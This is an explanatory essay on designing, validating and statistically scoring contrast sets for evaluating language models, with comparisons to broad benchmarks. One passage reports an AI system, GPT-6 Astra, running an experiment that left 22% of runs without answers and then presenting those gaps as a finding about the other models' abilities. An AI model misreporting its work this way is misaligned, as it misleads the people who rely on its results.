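Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, followed a procedure of this kind for 4,200 sets, each made up of a French question and two altered versions. The edits, which were meant to preserve the answer, dropped apostrophes or accents or added typing errors. Two models screened all the sets. Three people then reviewed 26 sets that had failed one model's screening or received an unusable response, and a random 210 of the others, drawn equally from every task and type of edit. The team replaced four sets.

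Even if an audit of 210 sets found no errors, up to about 1.4% of the unflagged sets, or nearly 60, could still be bad. Edits that change the answer are riskier than missing accents, so they call for a larger sample.

### A human baseline on originals and edits

After the labels pass review, people should answer a sample of the finished items under the same conditions as the models. The sample has to include both originals and edits, as in the 2020 contrast sets, to show whether editing made the items harder or less clear.

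CondaQA shows why the baseline should also cover each edit type. The table gives the share of cases in which people, or the best trained model of 2022, answered correctly for both the original and edited passages.

| Edit | People | UnifiedQA-v2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 93.7% | 72.8% |
| Scope of the negation | 86.5% | 55.7% |
| Negation reversed | 88.2% | 57.2% |

The model scored 17 points lower on scope edits than on paraphrases. People also scored lower on scope edits, by 7 points, so part of the model's difficulty with scope may come from unclear or demanding items. The model's drop was still 10 points larger than people's.

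The people who provide the human baseline should not be the ones who validated the items. Ravichander and colleagues used the same five answers to validate each question and to measure human accuracy, scoring each person's answer against the most common answer among the other four. Since a question generally stayed in the test only if at least four people agreed, human accuracy on those questions could not fall below 80%, however confusing they were. The validators also answered questions about the original and edited passages in the same task, which may have helped them notice the differences, whereas a model normally sees one version at a time.

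### Clues left by editing

Editing can create new annotation artifacts. If an edit in a grammar test produces a non-existent word, a model can reject the sentence because the word is rare, even if it doesn't know the rule. *TatBLiMP* (2026), a test of Tatar grammar, avoids this by changing one meaningful part of a word or sentence so that every word is still a real Tatar form but one is wrong in its context. A native speaker then checks each pair and rejects those in which the edited sentence is also grammatical.

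For longer texts, a designer can train a classifier to recognise the edits. Ravichander and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to classify a CondaQA passage as the original or one of the three types of edit, using only the passage. It was right 34.4% of the time, compared with 25.65% for always choosing the most common type. Most of the advantage came from passages with the negation reversed, where the missing negation sometimes revealed the edit.

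Recognising an edit matters only if it helps a model guess the answer. To test whether it does, the team trained a model on the questions without the passages. It answered 52.3% correctly, compared with 47.8% for always answering "No". Giving it the edit type as well raised its score only to 53.9%, so the edit type was almost useless as a clue.

The model without passages still passed 11.8% of the sets. It was given the same question for all four versions, so it gave the same answer each time and could pass only the sets in which no edit changed the answer. Those sets can't show whether a model detects an edit, so a designer should score them separately.

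The team also checked whether the edited passages read less naturally. Under an early GPT model, their average perplexity was 74.9 to 76.1, compared with 74.4 for the originals, so the edits had not made the text noticeably stranger. BERT and this GPT model are weak by current standards. A new test should repeat these checks with a current model, which might find clues they missed.

### How often an edit should change the answer

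Edits can also remove artifacts, but only under certain conditions. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) tried to work out these conditions in *Competency Problems*. They start from the strict standard that no single word in a test of language understanding should make one label more likely than another. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows it can also appear in a negative one.

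They model bias as a habit of rejecting certain items. Suppose that a word would appear equally often with "yes" and "no", but the writers discard a share r of the items in which it appears with "no". The share of the remaining items with "yes" is then

1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, two thirds of the items with this word have the answer "yes". Collecting more items the same way leaves the share at two thirds and only makes the bias easier to detect.

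A designer can look for such words with a standard statistical test:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of items containing the word, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without any bias. If 60% of the items containing a word are labelled "yes" and the expected share is 50%, z is 2 for 100 items and 6.3 for 1,000. When a designer tests thousands of words, some will reach a z of 2 by chance, so the cut-off has to be higher. The correction used in the paper puts it at about 5 for the 28,000 words in SNLI. Even "for" and "to" were clues to the "neutral" label.

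Now suppose that editors change the answer in a share s of the items, regardless of which words they contain. If a word went with "yes" in a share p of the originals, and the edits leave the word in place, it goes with "yes" in this share of the edited items:

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

When s is one half, the result is one half for any p, so the clue disappears. When s is 1, a share of two thirds becomes one third, so the word becomes an equally strong clue to "no". The paper therefore advises changing the answer about half the time.

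The result behind this advice applies to edited items used on their own, for example as a separate training set. It doesn't conflict with the definition of a contrast set, in which most edits change the answer, because a contrast set also includes the pivot. If a yes/no pivot has one answer-changing edit, every word the two versions share appears once with "yes" and once with "no", so none of those words can be a clue. The words that editors add or remove still need checking. For example, if editors usually turn "yes" into "no" by inserting "never", that word becomes a new artifact.

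The edits from 2020 fit the theory fairly well. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, 43% of the edits that a typical word appeared in changed the answer, and almost no words in the edited items were still clues to the answer. Edits to the IMDb film reviews always changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many clues as the originals.

However, the proof assumes that the words an editor changes are independent of one another and of whether the label changes. Real editors choose words for their effect on the answer. The paper acknowledges this, offers the result as a guideline, and advises monitoring the word counts throughout editing.

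Balancing single words is also not enough to remove all clues. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give an example in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* with four reviews, where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the word test finds no clues. But a model can memorise the four phrases, and will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing every combination of words as well would leave nothing for a model to learn.

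Some links between words and labels are also legitimate. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) disputes the assumption that all such links have the same status, and *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) points out that the label does depend on some words. A designer can therefore use the word test to list possible problem words, but has to judge each one. For example, "cat" is linked to contradiction because of how people happened to write SNLI, whereas "not" often helps make a hypothesis contradict its premise.

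### Measuring how small the edits are

The last check is whether the edits are as small as the designer intended. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, use this formula:

closeness = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer text)

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. The designer has to state whether it counts words or characters, because the choice affects the closeness score. In the SNLI premise about the older man, changing "with glasses" to "without glasses" replaces one of ten words, for a closeness of 0.90. The same edit inserts three characters, making the text 60 characters long, for a closeness of 0.95.

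Kalyvas and colleagues also compare the meanings of the two texts, using numerical representations from a language model. This suits paraphrases better than answer-changing edits, which are supposed to change the meaning. For those edits, they have a more useful measure, which works on datasets where people have marked the words that justify the label. It is the share of changes that fall on marked words, so an edit with three of its four changes on them scores 0.75. A low score can reveal a small edit that changes irrelevant details along with the one that matters.

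A designer should check the size of edits and their labels together, because asking a model for smaller edits can make it fail more often to change the label. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models edited descriptions of people to change their own predictions about income. The edits succeeded 97% of the time when there was no limit on size, but only 36% when the prompt asked for the smallest change. These figures measure changes in the models' own predictions rather than in gold labels, but a designer should expect a similar trade-off with gold labels.

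Dataset builders should publish the size of the actual edits rather than the size requested. Yu and colleagues aimed to add typing errors to 5% of the words in one version and 10% in the other, and report actual averages of 5.00% and 10.14%. Edits that change meaning vary much more in size, so an average could hide a few complete rewrites. Reporting the median and largest edit size for each edit type would reveal them.

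## Scoring sets and reading the numbers

Testers can score a model on contrast sets in several ways. Item accuracy is the share of all items, including pivots, that the model gets right. Accuracy on edited items leaves out the pivots. Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which the model gets every item right. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model gets the pivot right but an answer-preserving edit wrong. It differs from the label flip rate, which describes the edits rather than the model.

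The table gives invented results for three models on four sets. Each group of marks shows the pivot, an answer-changing edit and an answer-preserving control, in that order.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✗ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✗ |
| Set 2 | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✗ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✗ |
| Set 3 | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✗ ✓ | ✗ ✓ ✓ |
| Set 4 | ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| Item accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy on edited items | 75% | 63% | 75% |
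| Contrast consistency | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 0% | 50% |

All three models have the same item accuracy. Model A fails only one set, perhaps because it can't solve that problem in any form. Model B misses most of the answer-changing edits, as a model that ignored them would. Model C gets every answer-changing edit right but often fails when items are reworded. Consistency distinguishes A from the other two but not B from C. B's 63% accuracy on edited items is also misleading, because it averages 25% on the answer-changing edits and 100% on the controls. It is best to report accuracy on the two kinds of edit separately.

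A flip rate also needs a stated denominator. Model C's flip rate is 50% of all pairs, the denominator Han and colleagues use, but 67% of the three pairs whose pivot it solved. The second figure is fairer for comparing a strong model with a weak one, because the weak model solves fewer pivots and so has fewer chances to flip.

### Set size and chance levels

Consistency falls as sets grow, even for the same model. If a model gets each item right with probability p, independently of the others, it passes a set of k items with probability pᵏ. At 90% per item, it passes 81% of pairs, 66% of four-item sets and 53% of six-item sets.

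Scores from sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable. In the 2020 results, consistency was 77.8% on IMDb and 59.0% on BoolQ, but IMDb sets have two items and BoolQ sets average 5.8. A tester can make these scores more comparable by scoring each edit as a pair with its pivot, then averaging the pairs within each set so that large sets don't dominate.

Chance levels depend on set size too. A model that guesses among m options passes a set of k items with probability (1/m)ᵏ, which is 25% for a true/false pair and about 6% for a pair with four options. A model that always answers "true" scores 0% on pairs of one true and one false claim. More generally, if a model answers "true" with probability b regardless of the claim, its expected pair score is

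b(1 − b)

This reaches its maximum of 25% when b is 50%, and falls to 9% when b is 90%. A pair score clearly below 25% suggests that the model usually gives both claims the same answer and so ignores the edit.

In the 2024 results for NoCha, which tests models on pairs of claims about novels, the open models scored between 3.9% and 22.5%. The lowest, Gemma-10M, passed 39 of 1,001 pairs, about what a model would score if it gave the same answer 96% of the time. The highest, Command R, passed 100 of 445, close enough to the 25% expected by chance that it may have been guessing.

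A model can also score lower because it has trouble with the prompt. Karpinska and colleagues found that the open models struggled to follow the instructions, so they also tried a simpler prompt that asked only for "true" or "false". Phi-3-mini then scored 14.5% instead of 9.3%, though on a somewhat different selection of pairs, while Command R+ fell from 17.3% to 13.7%. To find out what went wrong, a tester can count how often a model answered "true" to both claims, "false" to both, or got both wrong. A model that got both wrong responded to the edit, but in the wrong direction.

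A pivot and its control share an answer, so the chance level is different. If half the answers are "true", a model that always says "true" passes half of these pairs, while a model that guesses at random passes a quarter.

### Comparing consistency with two accuracies

If a model's results on pivots and edits are independent, its expected consistency on pairs is its accuracy on pivots multiplied by its accuracy on edits, as in the parsing example from 2020. Measured consistency below this product suggests that the model repeats its answer within a pair, while consistency above it suggests that its errors tend to fall in the same sets. Some clustering of errors is normal because a difficult passage is usually difficult in both versions.

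The parser's 17.3%, against an expected 30%, corresponds to these counts of sentence pairs, with the counts expected under independence in brackets.

| | Edited sentence right | Edited sentence wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 26 (45) | 71 (52) |
| Original wrong | 43 (24) | 10 (29) |

The parser got exactly one version right in 114 of the 150 pairs, compared with about 77 expected if its results on the two versions were independent. A parser that always repeated its first choice would have got exactly one right in all 150.

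On IMDb, the product of the two accuracies is 0.938 × 0.842 = 0.79, close to the observed consistency of 77.8%. This is weak evidence of independence, because high accuracies confine consistency to a narrow range. If the accuracies are a and b, consistency must be at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of a and b. For IMDb, that range is 78.0% to 84.2%, and the observed figure is slightly below it. Rounding can't explain the gap, so the three figures can't all describe the same answers to the same 488 pairs.

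The original score may come from a larger pool of reviews, since Gardner and colleagues say they tested each system on "the original test set". If the system's accuracy on the pivots alone was 92%, the product would be 77.5%, and the result would fit independence. If it was 93.6%, the system must have given the same label to both versions in every set it failed. We can't tell from the published figures which is true, so a tester should always report accuracy on the pivots. The parsing comparison doesn't have this problem, because its original score covers exactly the 150 prepositions in the pairs.

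BoolQ shows the opposite pattern to parsing. The system scored 86.1% on the originals and 71.1% on the edits. If its errors were independent, consistency would be about 17% for sets of average size, and only 19% even if it had got every original right. The observed consistency was 59%, so the errors were concentrated in a minority of the sets.

### Margins of error

A margin of error depends on what the score is meant to describe. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A tester who wants to know how well a model handles negation in general needs the second, which has a wider margin because a different sample of pivots would have given a different score.

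For consistency, each set counts as one observation that either passes or fails. If c is the consistency and n is the number of sets, the standard error and the approximate 95% confidence interval are

SE = √(c(1 − c) / n) and c ± 1.96 × SE

BoolQ's 59% on 70 sets has a standard error of 5.9 points and a margin of about 11.5 points, so the interval runs from about 47% to 71%. Using the 409 items as n would wrongly shrink the margin to less than 5 points.

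This formula fails near 0% and 100%. If a model passed all of 20 sets, it would give a margin of zero. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods in simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items and recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail scores:

(c + z²/2n ± z√(c(1 − c)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96. For 20 passes out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. For the 70 BoolQ sets, the interval is almost the same as the simpler one.

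Item accuracy needs more care because items in a set are related. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the ordinary one.

In a contrast set, accounting for the pairing can also lower the standard error. A model that always gives the same answer to both versions gets exactly one item right in every pair, so its item accuracy is 50% whichever pairs the designer draws. The parser came close to this. Its item accuracy was 55.3%, with a standard error of 2.9 points if the 300 items are treated as independent and 2.0 points when calculated from the 150 pairs.

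Another method is to resample whole sets. A program draws as many sets as the test contains, with replacement, and recalculates the score. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This bootstrap works for almost any measure, but Arawjo found that most versions gave intervals that were too narrow on tests with fewer than 100 items. For a small test, the Wilson interval is safer for consistency. For item accuracy, the tester can treat each set's share of correct items as one score and calculate the standard error from those scores.

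Sets can also be related to each other. NoCha has about 15 pairs per novel, and a model that misunderstands a novel may fail many of its pairs, so the tester should resample whole novels rather than individual pairs.

### Comparing two models

Two models that take the same test should be compared set by set. The table shows invented results for 200 sets.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 90 | 30 |
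| A fails | 16 | 64 |

Model A's consistency is 60% and B's is 53%. The models had the same result on 154 sets, which provide no evidence about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 46. If the models were equally good, each of these sets would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

z = (30 − 16) / √(30 + 16) = 2.06

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.04, so a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of 0.16, because it would treat variation in the sets' difficulty as separate noise for each model. The 95% interval for the 7-point difference is about 0.4 to 13.6 points, which is more informative than the p-value because it shows that B may be almost as good as A or much worse.

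Versions of the test can disagree in borderline cases. The exact version gives a p-value of 0.054 here, while the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.040. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar disagreement for two open models on the HellaSwag benchmark, where the standard version gave 0.049 and the exact version 0.054. Arawjo recommends mid-p for small tests. Testers should choose a version before they see the results.

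### How many sets a comparison needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, a test needs about

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²) / δ²

sets, where D is the share of sets that exactly one of the two models passes. Kotawala works out the number for scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30 between the models' results, which makes D about 33%. Detecting this five-point difference takes 1,028 items. For consistency, N counts sets, so a test with four items per set would need more than 4,000 items. If the models disagreed on only 15% of sets, about 460 sets would be enough.

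The largest of the ten contrast sets from 2020 has 974 sets, which is short of 1,028. With BoolQ's 70 sets, a comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more, under the same assumptions. Small tests can still show that a model fails badly, but they can't rank models of similar strength.

Common sample-size calculators make it easy to underestimate N. Kotawala shows that a user who takes the output of G*Power or R's pwr package for two separate groups, then multiplies it by one minus the correlation, gets 515 instead of 1,028. Miller's example of 969 questions for a three-point difference can also mislead, because it assumes graded scores that vary much less than pass/fail results. With the variability in Kotawala's example, detecting a three-point difference would take about 2,850 sets.

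A comparison needs even more sets when the sets are related. Kotawala compared two models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, and 432 questions seemed enough to confirm their 6.6-point gap. But the gap came mainly from a few subjects, and accounting for this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains.

### Repeated runs and several edit types

Testers often run a test several times because a model may answer the same item differently each time. Repeated runs don't add new sets, so five runs of 70 sets still give a sample of 70. Miller recommends averaging a model's results on each question, then calculating the standard error from those averages. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, two runs reduce the variance of the score by a third compared with one run, and six runs reduce it by five ninths, but no number of runs can reduce it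 by more than two thirds because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, just to reduce noise, because doing so can change the average score and make results vary more from question to question.

To score consistency, the tester can estimate each item's success rate over the runs and multiply the rates within each set. If a model gets the pivot right in four of five runs and the edit right in three of five, its estimated chance of passing the pair is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The rates can be multiplied because the model answers each item separately, so its answers within a run are independent. Requiring every answer in every run to be right is much stricter. A model with a 95% chance on each item would pass 90% of pairs in a single run, but only 60% if it had to get both items right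 in all five runs.

Testing many edit types increases the risk of false alarms. With ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant even if no real difference exists. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten would need a p-value below 0.005. Each edit type then needs about 70% more sets to keep the same statistical power. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. Arawjo recommends the Shaffer or Romano–Wolf methods for comparing several models on the same items, because the simpler corrections can be too cautious in that case.

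A tester can compare negation edits with event-order edits in a paired test if each pivot has both. If the edits come from different pivots, the comparison also reflects differences between the pivots. Edit types are also harder to compare when an edit has more than one tag. In the 2020 MATRES set, which covers the order of events in time, 49% of edits changed the order in which events appear, 31% changed a tense, 24% changed a word such as "before", and 10% changed something else. These shares add up to 114% because some edits have more than one tag.

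### Strict and generous answer matching

When answers are free text, exact matching can reject correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, and these errors add up across a set as label errors do. If exact matching rejects 3% of correct answers, a model that answers every item correctly will still fail about 11% of four-item sets.

Generous matching can reward a model for ignoring the edit, because the old and new answers often share words. Suppose an edit changes the answer from "southern railway bridge" to "northern railway bridge". F1 gives partial credit for shared words, so a model that repeats the old answer scores 0.67 despite being wrong. Before running any model, the designer should take each edit that changes the answer and score the pivot's gold label as a response to the edited item. If the old answer receives credit, the item needs a stricter matching rule.

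Accuracy and consistency should also use the same rule for what counts as a correct answer. For DROP, Quoref and ROPES, Gardner and colleagues counted an answer as correct for consistency if its F1 was above 0.8, but reported accuracy as average F1 or exact match. The product of those accuracies is therefore not comparable with the consistency figures.

A language model can judge matches more flexibly, but its mistakes may favour one of the models being tested. If the judge wrongly rejects 3% of one model's correct answers and 8% of another's, two perfect models will appear to be five points apart. Adding more items won't remove this gap, and it may well be statistically significant. Arawjo found that a judge can produce such false findings even when it agrees closely with people on simple right/wrong labels.

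Evaluators can correct the judge's scores by having people label a random sample of the same answers and measuring the judge's errors on that sample. Arawjo's software does this with prediction-powered inference and requires at least 15 human labels and 50 judged items. On a contrast set, the sample should include answers from every model and every edit type, since the judge may make different mistakes on each.

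## What contrast sets show that broad benchmark scores do not

A broad benchmark and a contrast set can start from the same questions and still measure different things, so they support different decisions.

| | Broad benchmark | Contrast set |
|---|---|---|
| What it samples | Items on many topics, as people happened to write or collect them | A few pivots, and small edits that someone chose with a particular ability in mind |
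| What a score of 80% means | The model got 80% of the items right | The model got every item right in 80% of the sets |
| Decisions it can support | Which models to shortlist, and whether models are improving overall | Whether a model makes a particular mistake too often for a particular use |
| What it leaves open | Whether the model used the detail that matters | How the model handles anything the editors didn't think of |

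Suppose a housing charity wants a model to answer tenants' questions about their leases, and 5% of the questions depend on an exception that begins with "unless". A model that gets 20% of these questions and 96% of the others right will score about 92% overall. It gives wrong advice to most tenants whose questions depend on an exception, yet it scores only about four points lower than a model that gets 96% of both kinds right.

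A contrast set of a few dozen pairs that adds and removes such exceptions would expose the problem. But 95% of tenants ask about something else, so its score would be a very poor estimate of how many tenants get wrong advice, and the charity needs both figures.

### How an average hides opposite strengths

Two hypothetical models, P and Q, take a benchmark with 100 questions each on arithmetic, history and negation. The negation questions are yes/no questions about short passages, and the correct answer to 80 of them is "no".

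| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 90% | 70% |
| History | 70% | 90% |
| Negation | 80% | 80% |
| Average | 80% | 80% |
| Negation pairs with both versions right | 0% | 64% |

The average hides the models' opposite strengths in arithmetic and history, but the scores for each subject show them without a contrast set.

The difference behind the tie on negation is harder to detect. Model P answers "no" whenever a passage contains a negation, which is right for exactly 80 of the questions. Model Q answers from the content of the passage and gets a fifth of the questions wrong. If an editor then moves the negation within each passage so that the correct answer changes, P answers "no" to both versions, so it gets one right in every pair and passes none. Q passes about 64% of the pairs (0.8 × 0.8) if its errors on the two versions are independent.

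A tester could also catch P by splitting the negation score by gold label, since P gets every "no" question right and every "yes" question wrong. That works only if the tester thinks of that split. An answer-changing edit can catch a shortcut that nobody has identified, as long as the edit leaves the misleading clue in place.

### Close totals in current results

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two of the leading models of autumn 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics, but it scored 164 on software engineering, where Fable scored 167. Someone who used the overall index to choose a model for writing software would have picked the wrong one.

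These gaps are small. On the same scale, Epoch AI scored GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) at 161, a pace at which two or three points correspond to two or three months of progress. The confidence interval for Fable 5 alone runs from 158 to 169. Scores can also change after publication. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, two points higher than in Lee's comparison.

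An overall score also depends on which subjects the benchmark's designers include. GDPx, a benchmark from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. They leave out fields such as government and real estate because they want to track the work where the strongest models will matter most. A benchmark that gave software more weight might have ranked a different model first.

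Epoch AI's tests on its own tasks show the clearest recent gap between an index and actual work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the tests, in October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee. Epoch still counts such work as a failure because a person would have to find and fix the mistakes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about those models' abilities.

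Hong and colleagues give three reasons why models can do better on benchmarks than at useful work. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by human performance. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train models for the benchmark.

In October, the two leaders were close on the index and tied on the work tasks, so the two results were consistent. But with only 11 tasks in the round, a difference between them could easily have gone undetected.

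These results show the limits of a single index, but they are not evidence for contrast sets, because Epoch's tasks are not minimal pairs. They don't show whether a contrast set would have predicted the models' failures.

### A perfect retrieval score and a poor score on novels

NoCha, the test with pairs of claims about novels, allows a more direct comparison. The "needle in a haystack" test, a popular way in 2024 to test whether models could use long texts, hides a sentence in a long document and asks the model to find it. Karpinska and colleagues compared their NoCha results with published needle test results on documents of 128,000 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on the basic needle test and averaged 89.6% over eight versions of it, most of them harder. It scored 40.2% on NoCha.

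Some of this difference comes from scoring pairs instead of single claims. If a model's errors were independent, getting 63% of single claims right would be enough to pass 40% of NoCha pairs. Requiring two correct answers in a row on the eight needle tests would likewise reduce 89.6% to about 80%, which still leaves a gap of about 40 points. The two results come from slightly different versions of GPT-4 Turbo, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

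The larger cause is probably the task itself. A hidden sentence stands out because it is unrelated to the surrounding text, whereas the evidence for a claim about a novel is part of the story, and the reader often has to combine several parts of it. Even on the few NoCha pairs that require only a sentence or two of the book, the models averaged 59.8%.

The comparison therefore shows that GPT-4 Turbo's perfect retrieval score did not mean it could judge claims about a book. It can't show how much the minimal pairs helped expose this. Single claims about the same novels would also have revealed much of the weakness, though a model that always answered "true" would have got half of them right.

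The needle tests were more useful for comparing models. They are part of RULER, a larger set of artificial tests with long documents, and Karpinska and colleagues list five models tested on both RULER and NoCha.

| Model | RULER | NoCha |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.2% | 40.2% |
| Command R | 76.0% | 19.6% |
| Command R+ | 63.1% | 17.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 43.3% | 9.3% |

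The five models rank in the same order on RULER and NoCha. On NoCha, the last three scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so their order there means little, but RULER correctly separated the two stronger models from the rest. Someone could have used RULER to pick the best of the five, but not to find out whether any of them could be trusted with a novel.

### The argument that accuracy is enough

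If models become consistent as they become accurate, testing consistency separately may be a waste of effort. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, using results from nine open models on six datasets that range from film reviews (IMDb) to graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

They drew 100 items from each dataset and ran every item in 24 ways, combining two wordings of the prompt, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise (including none) and two temperatures. None of these changes should affect the answer. A model counted as consistent on an item only if it gave the same answer all 24 times, whether or not that answer was right.

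Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency, which rose by slightly more than one point for each point of accuracy. On IMDb, where the models were 95 to 97% accurate, they were consistent on 81 to 94% of the items, but they were much less consistent on harder datasets. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that consistency depends mainly on how well a model has mastered a task and that researchers should put less emphasis on measuring it separately.

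If a model often changes its answers to very hard questions when the prompt changes slightly, it may be guessing because it doesn't know the answers, and may not be fragile in general. Testing it on easier questions would show whether it is.

The comparison with chance is less impressive than it looks. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculate how consistent a model would be if it had the same chance of success on every item and every run. At 97% accuracy, it would get all 24 runs right on only 48% of the items. The models did far better than this, but so would any model whose chance of success varied widely between items. A model that always solved the same 97 items out of 100 and always gave the same wrong answers to the other three would be 100% consistent.

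The 92.4% also combines differences between datasets with differences between models. Average accuracy ranged from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDb, so much of the relationship reflects how hard the datasets are. A tester usually has to choose between models for one task, where accuracy can be a poor guide. The IMDb results span two points of accuracy but 13 points of consistency. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the items and the smaller one on 56%. With 100 items, chance is unlikely to produce a 22-point gap, and the larger model was also much more consistent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

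Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also examine ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables that includes commercial models and measures robustness by how much the score on each item varies. The results show the same overall pattern and similar exceptions. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2 72B scored 85% and 86% on one dataset, but their robustness was 61% and 75%. On another, Llama 3.1 8B was consistently wrong, with an accuracy of 4% and the highest robustness of all 14 models (63%).

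The paper states some of its limits. It tested no commercial models in its main experiment, and it used only mild changes that preserve the answer. The paraphrases reworded each dataset's prompt template rather than each question, so the experiment mostly shows how models react to different instructions around the same question. The models also had to give a final answer without writing out their reasoning.

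### Does accuracy predict success on answer-changing edits?

A rough version of the same calculation is possible for the 2020 contrast sets. Across the ten datasets, systems' scores on the original items explain about 94% of the variation in their scores on the edited items, slightly more than the 92.4% for answer-preserving changes. The calculation has only ten data points, with one system per dataset and several different scoring rules, but it suggests that ordinary accuracy also predicts performance on answer-changing edits fairly well.

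The contrast sets still provided information that the original scores did not. On the original items, the system for DROP, the test of reasoning with numbers, scored 79.9, and the system that judged sentences about photos scored 76.4. On the edited items, the DROP system scored 54.2, about 12 points below what the overall trend would predict, while the photo system scored 61.1. Nobody could have known the trend, or that scores would fall by between 5 and 26 points, without first writing the edits.

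Comparing different models on a single dataset shows a similar pattern. For the eight MATH-Perturb models listed earlier, accuracy on the original problems explains about 95% of the variation in accuracy on the hard versions. The models range from very weak to very strong, which makes a close relationship likely. So a large difference in accuracy on the original problems usually predicts which model will do better on the hard versions. Original accuracy is much less useful for predicting which of two similarly accurate models will do better, or how far either model's accuracy will fall.

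Direct evidence also shows that consistency under answer-preserving edits can't replace a test with answer-changing edits. The model in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* finished training with a nearly perfect score on answer-preserving edits and a very low one on answer-changing edits. A model that ignores every edit looks ideal by the measure that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use. Their advice to put less emphasis on robustness is reasonable for harmless prompt changes on tasks that models have mastered, but their experiment gives no reason to drop answer-changing edits.

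### What a good score on a contrast set leaves open

Passing a contrast set is weaker evidence than failing one, because a pass covers only the few inputs someone wrote. If a model passes all of 60 sets built from randomly chosen leases, we can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 5% of similar sets with the same kinds of edits. If the editors changed exceptions that begin with "unless" but none that begin with "provided that", we learn very little about how the model handles the second phrase.

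A contrast set's score depends on its editors' idea of the ability being tested, and adding more pivots would not solve this problem. A designer can draw pivots at random from a pool of leases, so the score is some evidence of how the model would do on the rest of the pool. But the designer can't draw edits at random, because no list exists of all the changes that might matter. Two careful teams could therefore give the same model quite different scores. A broad benchmark also reflects its authors' choices, but it usually has many more authors and topics, so one person's blind spot has less effect.

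Another difficulty is that people don't use models by giving them minimal pairs. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) examined this problem in machine translation in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*. A common test there gives a model two translations that differ in one respect and checks which one it assigns a higher probability. In ordinary use, the model has to write a translation itself, and it may never produce anything like either of the two in the test. If so, which one it rates as more probable has little practical importance.

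Vamvas and Sennrich argue that results on minimal pairs predict a model's general behaviour only if there is good reason for the hypothesis being tested and the test sentences resemble what the model will deal with in use. The first condition matters because their experiments show that such tests can produce false positives, which support a false claim about the model. To meet the second, they recommend building the pairs from machine-written translations instead of human ones, and they released an English–German test made this way.

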